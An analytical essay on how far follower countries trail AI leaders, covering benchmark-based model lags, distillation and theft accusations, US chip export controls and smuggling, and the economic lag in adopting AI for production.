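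Stealing a model's weights would give a competitor the whole model at once, without having to train it. But the competitor wouldn't get the data, methods or staff needed to build the next model. The stolen copy would fall behind as the leader improved, and to keep up, the competitor would have to steal again or learn to do the research itself.

A competitor can use several of these routes at once, for example by reading the leader's papers, hiring one of its engineers and distilling its public model. When the competitor's model catches up, outsiders can measure the total delay but can't tell how much of it to attribute to each route.

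### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the lag with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. They find the most recent leading model that the follower's model can match and count the months since its release.

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

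The four-month figure rests on a lenient test of when an open model has caught up. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled scores and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it won in as few as 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

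Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and American companies built every model that led the index in those years. The open-weight lag is shorter partly because some open-weight models, such as Llama, are American.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting the same exam. The chance that model i solves task j is

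p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI estimated these numbers from 35 models and 16 benchmarks in five fields, and it had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results. V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report suggested a lag of about two months.

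The difference depends on which tests are included. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on each of three sets of mathematics competition problems, at most three points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent.

CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level overall with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have meant a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, while Opus 4.6, which is older than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, scored 60 per cent.

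*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only computer security. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on a few longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. From these results, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months.

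V4 Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest model even when it came out. So V4 Pro lagged further behind on that test than AISI's range suggests. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The lag in computer security may have grown since then. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its security index, scored as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

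| Source | Follower | Period or release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in computer security |
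| AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, computer security | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, computer security | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### What a lag in test scores leaves out

Estimates of the lag can vary a lot even for a single model, such as Kimi K3. The day after K3's release in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). scaling01 puts K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to coding and to tasks that a model carries out on its own, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's broader index.

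British and American government testers found a bigger gap in computer security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a test of turning browser flaws into working attacks, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. The testers did not give the lag in months.

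Scores on public benchmarks also tend to make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch suggests that developers of open models tune them more heavily for public benchmarks. But private tests may exaggerate the gap if the testers rent open models from hosting companies that run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the Chinese models on servers it controlled.

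The most important limitation of these measurements is that they give the age of the leading model that a follower can match today, not the time the follower will take to match today's leading model. That time is the diffusion lag, and nobody can observe it until the follower catches up. The two numbers are the same if both sides improve steadily, but they differ when the leader makes a sudden jump.

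scaling01 tries to estimate the forward-looking lag for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. By the author's trend line, Chinese models will match its score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. This is a rough forecast. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so the author converted one from Anthropic's own index.

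A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. According to the same author, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. If so, a follower four to eight months behind can complete tasks only half to a quarter as long as the leader's.

Scores are also weak evidence of whether a model is good enough for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although it was a sensation in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. The lag that matters for an economy ends when a follower has a model useful enough to change production, which may be well after the follower matches an older model's score.

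Models that trail the leaders can be much cheaper to use. One attempt at AISI's long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. If a cheaper model can already do a task, it can be worth more than a more capable one. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. So a model half a year behind the leaders can still do work that would have taken skilled people.

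### Accusations of copying

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it published none. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was substantial evidence. In April a committee of the US House of Representatives called it highly likely, relying partly on a statement from OpenAI. During the peer review of its R1 paper, which Nature published that September, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by AI.

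In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical records. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is better evidence than OpenAI offered in 2025, but outsiders can't check the records. Anthropic also had an interest in making the accusation, since it cited the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

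Even if the campaigns happened as Anthropic described them, nobody outside the companies knows how much they helped. scaling01 looked for their effect in test scores and found that leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 also offers other explanations: catching up may be easier than leading, Chinese companies may have trained towards well-known tests, and the comparison follows the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

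Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 is weak in computer security, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a competitor that relied on their models' answers would learn less about security. If this is right, a leading company can protect an ability by limiting what customers can ask the model to do, without withdrawing the model.

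The best-supported case of stolen secrets involved know-how about computers rather than a model. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While involved with start-ups in China, he had copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and data-centre systems Google uses for AI. A civil case between two American companies was much weaker. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that it had hired xAI's engineers to get trade secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of the complaint because it didn't show wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

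Weights have leaked too, though in two well-known cases the source was someone with authorised access. In early 2023 Meta sent its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week it was on public file-sharing sites. In January 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Neither model was among the world's best. A government that stole a better one would have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record probably understates the amount of theft.

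### If the leader keeps its models to itself

The leader can slow all of these routes. If it doesn't sell access to its best model, competitors have no answers to distil, and outsiders may not know what the model can do. It can also publish less. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

Companies already hold models back for months, although the delays in the known examples are counted from different points. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. It released o3 almost four months after announcing it in December 2024, according to Epoch AI's dates.

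Citing Anthropic's documentation, scaling01 reports that the company's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, but isn't certain that it was the same version. In June, about three and a half months after staff first had access, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview.

The measured lags run from one release to another, so they leave out these delays. If a leader used its models internally for six weeks to three and a half months before release and followers released theirs immediately, a measured lag of four to eight months would mean a true lag of about five to eleven. But followers also test their models before release, so the true lag exceeds the measured one only by the difference between the leader's delay and the followers'. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety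 testing by American companies adds about a month.

Holding back a model for much longer would be expensive. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, which they attribute to coding and similar work. A company that kept its best model private would lose some of that income, and its American rivals could sell their models instead. Davidson argues at Forethought that a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would need its government to block many such sales, which would lower its output now but give it a larger share of world output later. He thinks this could happen if a small group seized power, or if a bloc of allies agreed to shut out its rivals. The government would also have to stop exports of advanced robots and other machines, since foreign engineers could reverse-engineer them.

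Keeping weights secret is a separate problem. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways attackers could steal them, and concludes that protecting them from the most capable governments would need security measures that did not yet exist. A model that only a few employees can use is easier to guard than one that serves millions of customers, but governments will try harder to steal a more valuable model.

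### How large a lead the software lag allows

The lag shrank between 2023 and 2025. Rivals needed more than a year to match GPT-4, but by December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap between open and closed models at 4–8 months. The lag has shown no clear trend since. Epoch's average rose from 3 months to 4. AISI's figure for computer security fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but Epoch's later estimate is at the top of that range. Most recent estimates based on broad sets of tests are 4–8 months.

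Suppose that a follower needed only software, and that its economy made full use of each model as soon as it had one. If the leader's output doubled every 35 years, as in today's rich countries, a lag of eight months would raise the leader's output relative to the follower's by about 1 per cent. If output doubled every year, a lag of four to eight months would multiply the leader's relative output by 1.26 to 1.6, and a leader that began with a quarter of world output would end up with 30 to 35 per cent.

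That country would need a lag ratio of about 1.6 to reach half of world output. Its economy would have to double every two and a half months if the lag were four months, or every five months if the lag were eight. Five months is within the range of Binder's fastest estimate. If its economy doubled once a year, the country would need a lag of 19 months, more than twice the longest recent estimate.

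The 11-month figure for Mythos Preview would change this, because output would then have to double only about every seven months. The answer therefore depends on whether jumps of that size become common and how long leaders keep the results to themselves. If output doubled every few months, each month of secrecy would also be more valuable, so leaders would have more reason than now to hold models back.

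## Chips, power and export controls

A competitor that has copied a model still needs computers to run it. One copy of Kimi K3's weights takes up 2.8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. One copy can serve many people at once, but a country that wanted AI to do much of its work would need large numbers of chips, data centres to house them and power stations to run them. If this argument is right, the software lag of four to eight months matters little compared with the time a follower takes to get enough computing power.

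### How long building takes

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, estimates that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. He cites an article in the trade publication Tom's Hardware, a Micron news release about a plant in Boise, Idaho, and a law firm's post about data centres. These sources are weak, but the ranges are plausible. According to the Tom's Hardware article, a chip plant takes twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan. Micron broke ground in Boise in September 2022 and, as of 2025, expected to start production there in 2027.

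If a follower had to wait that long while the leader's output doubled every year, the gap between them would be far larger than the software lag alone would cause.

| What the follower has to build | Lag | Lead factor | Share of a leader that began at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, fastest case | 1.25 years | 2.4 | 44% |
| Chip plant, fastest case | 2.5 years | 5.7 | 65% |
| Data centre, slowest case | 5.5 years | 45 | 94% |
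| Chip plant, slowest case | 6.5 years | 91 | 97% |

The trouble with this table is that the leader has to build too, and slow construction holds back its own growth. Suppose a dollar's worth of working plant makes A dollars' worth of output a year, the leader spends all its output on new plants, and each plant opens G years after the leader pays for it. Ignoring wear, the growth rate g then satisfies

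g = A·e^(−g·G)

If each plant produces half its own cost in output every year (A = 0.5, the value in Latham-Proença's benchmark) and plants open immediately, output doubles every 1.4 years. If plants take 2.5 years to build, output doubles every 2.7 years. A follower 2.5 years behind then has a lag ratio of 0.9, and the lead factor is 1.9, compared with 5.7 if output doubled every year. If plants take 6.5 years to build, output doubles every 4.1 years, and the lead factor over a follower 6.5 years behind is 3, compared with 91 if output doubled every year. For output to double every year when plants take 2.5 years to build, each plant would have to produce nearly four times its own cost every year.

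A hardware lag of several years produces a huge gap only if the leader builds much faster than the follower. Robots might make that possible, but the follower could buy them too, unless the leader refused to sell. Many followers would not need to build anything at first, since a company can rent computing power in another country within days. A follower that can't rent computing power, buy chips or import the machines that make them has to develop a whole industry, which could take far longer than building one plant.

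### Where the computing power is

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues listed the large AI computer clusters they could identify in March 2025 and found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity and China 15 per cent. Their list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

Production is even more lopsided. David Feith, in an analysis on the Hudson Institute's website, cites estimates for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In these estimates, American companies produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, produces the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The American figure is 43 to 111 times as large, but this ratio does not translate directly into national holdings, because Taiwan manufactures most of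 these chips and customers all over the world buy them.

China's stock of AI chips is harder to count because some of it is illegal. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, at the end of 2025. Chinese companies also use chips abroad. According to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, the Institute for Progress estimates that remote access to foreign data centres supplies 24 per cent of China's AI computing power. Malaysia is the biggest hub for this access.

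China has the advantage in electricity. It generates twice as much as the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, while some American states resist new data centres and American companies increasingly build abroad. The United States could therefore have chips it cannot power, while China has spare power but too few chips. A single figure for the hardware lag would not show that each country faces a different shortage.

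### American controls, 2022 to 2025

A follower can buy AI chips, make them, rent time on someone else's or smuggle them in. The US government first tried to stop China from buying and making them, in October 2022, by requiring licences for exports of advanced chips and restricting equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, and extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' operations abroad (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*). Japan and the Netherlands also restricted exports of chipmaking machines, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Restricting chips leaves a follower with fewer now, and restricting the machines delays the day when it can make enough of its own.

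In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, also added controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. The rule allowed exceptions for destinations that raised no security concerns. It was due to take effect on 15 May, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The bureau said the rule was too complex and would hold back American innovation.

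The replacement took 18 months. According to Reuters, companies in places such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence during that time and rent them to Chinese companies.

Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet the limits, and three months later it allowed them again (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government, according to the legal site JD Supra.

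### The H200 decision

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse a licence, but they now judge each application separately if the chip is slow enough and the exporter meets certain conditions.

The main limit is on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip's TPP must be below 21,000, and an H200's is about 16,000. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or use manufacturing capacity that American customers need. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers, so that banned users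 can't use the chips remotely.

Shipments of any one chip model to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. China can therefore get at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of that model. Because the cap is a proportion, the number China can buy rises with American purchases.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a commercial reason for the change. He said that permitting H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", according to a bureau release (2026). The policy allows sales of older chips to China but not the newest ones. By late 2026, the H20 and H200 were two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, according to the AFP report *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (Teleamazonas, 2026).

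The number of chips could still be large. Reuters reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If all of them arrived and were as fast as the H200, they would increase China's end-of-2025 stock of two million H100-equivalents by nearly half. But approved chips may not be delivered, and Chinese demand was uncertain. Roy (2026) notes in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that the White House adviser David Sacks said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200.

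### Closing the rental route

Chinese companies needed licences to buy advanced chips wherever they were based, but they could rent the same chips freely. In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule to stop this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it wanted to keep companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

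The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also cover chips already installed, if a data centre starts using them for such customers. Operators that already serve these customers have until February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. Mint reports an exemption for social media and other commercial uses. It will be hard to apply because companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance both run online businesses and build advanced models.

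Exporters also now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the repeal removed the control on model weights. So the American attempt to lengthen the diffusion lag depends mostly on hardware controls.

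Lawyers doubt that the bureau has the authority to make the rule. It used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, because the supplier ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. If a court ruled that the bureau lacked this authority, Chinese companies could rent computing power again.

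### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range has direct support and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The Institute for Progress puts smuggled chips at about 22 per cent of China's AI computing power in 2026.

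In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. One of the three was a co-founder of the company. In another case, according to an indictment that Mint describes, an American inspector went to a warehouse in South-East Asia to check on a company's servers. Staff showed him dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines, which had gone to China.

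Only eight export-control officers worked abroad in 2025. There should be 20 by the end of 2026, and there could be 65 a year later if Congress approves the budget request. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that reports the chips' location, but it has opposed a bill that would make such checks compulsory. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that the rental rule might increase smuggling, because small operators with only Chinese customers could find it more profitable to ship their chips to China.

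### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

China's chipmakers are much further behind than its AI developers. Feith reports that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, had been on sale for three months and was inferior to the H100 that Nvidia launched in 2022. That is a lag of about four years. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's output would then fall from at least 4.6 doublings behind Nvidia's in 2026 to about 6.6 by 2028.

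The gap between the two countries' models has not grown in the same way. It averaged seven months up to the end of 2025, and the Wall Street Journal puts it at about six months in late 2026. The newspaper expects the rental rule to widen it. No published estimate separates the effect of the controls from those of money, talent and distillation, and Chinese models might have caught up completely without the controls. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. This suggests that the controls slowed DeepSeek, but it doesn't show by how much.

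If AI does the work of employees, the number of copies a country can run may matter more than how good each one is. A country with models six months behind the leader's and a tenth of the leader's chips could run roughly a tenth as many AI workers. Its economy would be much further behind than its models, and most of that gap would not show up in benchmarks, which measure model quality.

By contrast, *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that controls on the computing power used for training might not prevent China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. Good open models need less computing power to run, so a Chinese factory can use one, collect data from its own machines and improve its production without cutting-edge chips. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policy concentrates on efficient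 models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world, partly because computing power and capital are scarce.

Which view is right depends on where the growth comes from. If most of it comes from AI that does office work and research, the number of chips limits growth. If it comes from factories that run well on modest models, China can grow quickly with the chips it has. The robot economies that Binder describes need both the AI work and the factories, so a chip shortage could slow the follower later even if it doesn't at first.

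### Do controls build up a rival?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his allies argue that export controls give the Chinese market to competitors such as Huawei. When Nvidia can't accept an order, a Chinese company gets the sale, along with money for research and experience in production. In time, China would make good chips itself, and the United States would have lost both the sales and the ability to restrict China's supply. If this is right, the controls lengthen the diffusion lag at first but eventually shorten it.

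Sacks's remark about the H200 supports half of this argument. If China turned down chips it could buy, its government must value a domestic industry very highly. But the remark also suggests that the drive for self-sufficiency would continue if the controls ended. China made domestic chip production a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, seven years before the first controls. The restrictions probably added urgency and customers to an existing policy.

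The best reply to Huang's argument is that Huawei can't fill the orders. More customers help a chipmaker only if it can expand production, and the restrictions on chipmaking machines limit that. His argument would be much stronger if the United States restricted chips but let China buy the machines. Epoch forecasts that Huawei's output will shrink relative to Nvidia's, which supports the reply. But the forecast covers only two years, and China may need a decade or more to develop its own machines.

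Britain's ban on machinery exports failed partly because a mechanic could rebuild a spinning frame from memory. Nobody could do that with the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes them, with parts from hundreds of specialist suppliers.

### A delay or a permanent gap

Export controls that make a one-time cut in a follower's computing power cause only a limited delay. According to estimates from the Institute for Progress, remote access and smuggling together supply about 46 per cent of China's AI computing power. If China lost all of that at once and the remainder doubled every year, it would return to its present level in about 11 months. If it lost only the remote access, recovery would take about five months.

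The delay is longer if the lost sources were also growing. Suppose the follower's computing power then doubles every 18 months while the leader's doubles every 12. The ratio between them doubles every three years for as long as the controls last. If the policy is instead to sell only old chips, and the follower can always buy enough of the chips the leader used two years ago, the lag stays at two years and the ratio grows only if the leader's growth speeds up.

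A gap can also close when the controls end. Sytsma assumes that a lead in hardware fades through trade, imitation and rivals' investment, so that its logarithm halves every two to seven years. A sixteenfold lead would fall to fourfold after one halving and to twofold after two, which would take about four years at the fast end of that range and about 14 at the slow end. Fourteen years would be a very long time in an economy that doubles every year or two.

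The gap becomes permanent in Sytsma's model only if something offsets this fading. The leader can invest its extra income in more hardware, but at the values he considers, this roughly balances the fading at best. For the gap to last, the extra hardware must also improve the leader's AI, for example because wider use produces training data. Export controls can hold a follower back long enough for that to happen, but they don't cause that improvement.

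### If chip production doubled quickly

If chip production doubled every year, about half of the world's chips would be less than a year old. Chips that a follower had bought or smuggled before the boom would soon matter little, and its computing power would depend almost entirely on its access to new ones. Export controls would then be far more powerful than they are now, unless smugglers could increase their shipments just as fast.

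No country could double its chip production every year by itself. American companies design the best AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply wafers, chemicals and processing machines. ASML delivers only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year. Doubling chip production every year for five years would take roughly 32 times as many machines, unless the new plants used each one more efficiently. Growth in the country where the boom started would be limited by its slowest essential supplier.

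A leader could try to replace its suppliers. Forethought imagines a leading country that suddenly stops trading and has to rediscover what ASML knows. In its example, output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. Recovery would take 19 months if output doubled every year, and about seven weeks if it doubled every month. So the faster the boom, the sooner a leader could recover from breaking with its suppliers, if its AI systems could work out how to make the suppliers' products. Forethought thinks a gradual separation is more likely.

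Suppliers could also do well without leading in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects some countries to gain economically from controlling just one irreplaceable part of the supply chain. Forethought points out that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German factories, so the first self-replicating robots might be German, and any later generations they built would start out in Germany too.

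The boom would then take place across a bloc that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, while the controls kept China out. Forethought considers this the most likely way for a leader to outgrow its rivals, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. The bloc would have to stay united, because a supplier that resumed sales of chipmaking machines to China would shorten the lag for everyone the controls were meant to exclude.

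China could retaliate by withholding critical minerals that go into Nvidia's chips, because it dominates their supply. This would not shorten China's own lag, but it could slow the leader. If China were five years behind and the leader's output doubled every 12 months, the lead factor would be 32. If a mineral shortage stretched the doubling time to 18 months, the lead factor would fall to about 10.

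## The delay in putting AI to use in production

AI raises a country's output when firms hand work over to it, and to do that they usually have to buy equipment, connect it to their records, train staff and give up old ways of working. Good models and enough chips to run them do not raise output by themselves. Latham-Proença has a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, partly for advice on trading cryptocurrency. The friend gets new models about as soon as an American does, but Benin's farms, ports and workshops run much as they did before.

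### When a machine becomes cheaper than a worker

In his technical note, Latham-Proença treats production as a long list of necessary tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing a tax return. If machines do a fraction f of the tasks and people do the rest, output is

Y = (K ÷ f)^f × (A·L ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f)

K is the stock of machines, L the number of workers and A each worker's productivity. While people still do many of the tasks, each extra machine adds less to output than the last. As f approaches 1, these diminishing returns disappear because machines can do everything needed to make more machines, and growth speeds up.

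Firms choose which tasks to automate by comparing costs. After t years, a machine in country j can do task i at a cost of

ωⱼ·κᵢ·e^(−λt)

κ measures how hard the task is to automate, and λ is the yearly rate at which machine costs fall. ω covers everything that makes machines dearer or less useful in that country, such as high interest rates, tariffs, power cuts and a shortage of engineers. A firm switches when this cost falls below the cost of having a person do the same work. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's pay but also process fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs by much less than thirtyfold.

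The task is equally hard everywhere, so its difficulty doesn't affect the lag between the dates at which two countries automate it. The lag depends on the poorer country's cost disadvantage, which is how many times higher its ratio of machine cost to labour cost is than the richer country's. It equals log₂ of that disadvantage multiplied by the time machine costs take to halve. A tenfold disadvantage takes 3.3 halvings to overcome, so the lag is ten years if machine costs halve every three years and 20 months if they halve every six months.

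Latham-Proença illustrates the disadvantage in a post for general readers, Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Suppose a robot with a total cost of $50,000 a year can replace one worker. An employer would save $15,000 a year in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but lose $48,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. If both workers were equally productive, Lilongwe's disadvantage would be about 32-fold, and with a three-year halving time it would lag by 15 years. If the worker in Lilongwe were a third as productive, the lag would be about ten years.

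Faster progress shortens the lag and the leader's own transition in the same proportion. If machine costs halved every six months instead of every three years, a 15-year transition would take two and a half years, and a 10-year lag would shrink to 20 months.

But the gap in output would change, because it depends on the leader's doubling time. After full automation, that depends on how much a machine produces and how much output people reinvest, and neither appears in the formula for the lag. If the leader ends up growing at 18 per cent a year in both cases, a ten-year lag produces a gap of 4.95 and a 20-month lag a gap of only 1.3. So a faster fall in machine costs helps followers, unless it also lets machines multiply faster. Installing equipment and reorganising firms would reduce this benefit. If they added two years to the 20 months, the gap would be 1.8.

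### The central scenario

In Latham-Proença's central scenario, the leader's growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 18 per cent over 15 years. The share of tasks that machines do follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. He converts that share into growth by adding 5 per cent to the growth rate, to account for machines wearing out, and multiplying the total by 1.13 for each further tenth of human tasks that machines take over. He calls this an approximation.

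The followers are the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China, which he counts among the leaders. Their average income is $4,200 a year and would grow by 2.5 per cent a year without AI. They get the same boost to growth as the leaders, but ten years later. After 25 years, their income would be 4.95 times as high without the lag as with it.

The lag ratio gives the same answer. An economy growing continuously at 18 per cent a year doubles in 3.85 years, so a ten-year lag covers 2.6 doublings. Subtracting 0.29 of a doubling for the growth that would have happened anyway leaves 2.31, and 2^2.31 is 4.95. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether the inputs are right.

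The simple ratio does hide how slowly the gap opens. The table applies his equations year by year.

| Years since the leader's boom began | Leader's growth rate | Gap caused by the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 12.2% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 18% | 4.95 |

Followers lose almost nothing from the delay in the first five years, and most of the loss comes after the tenth. A country that used the first decade to shorten its lag could therefore avoid much of the gap. Latham-Proença puts the value of each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of what the world produces in a year.

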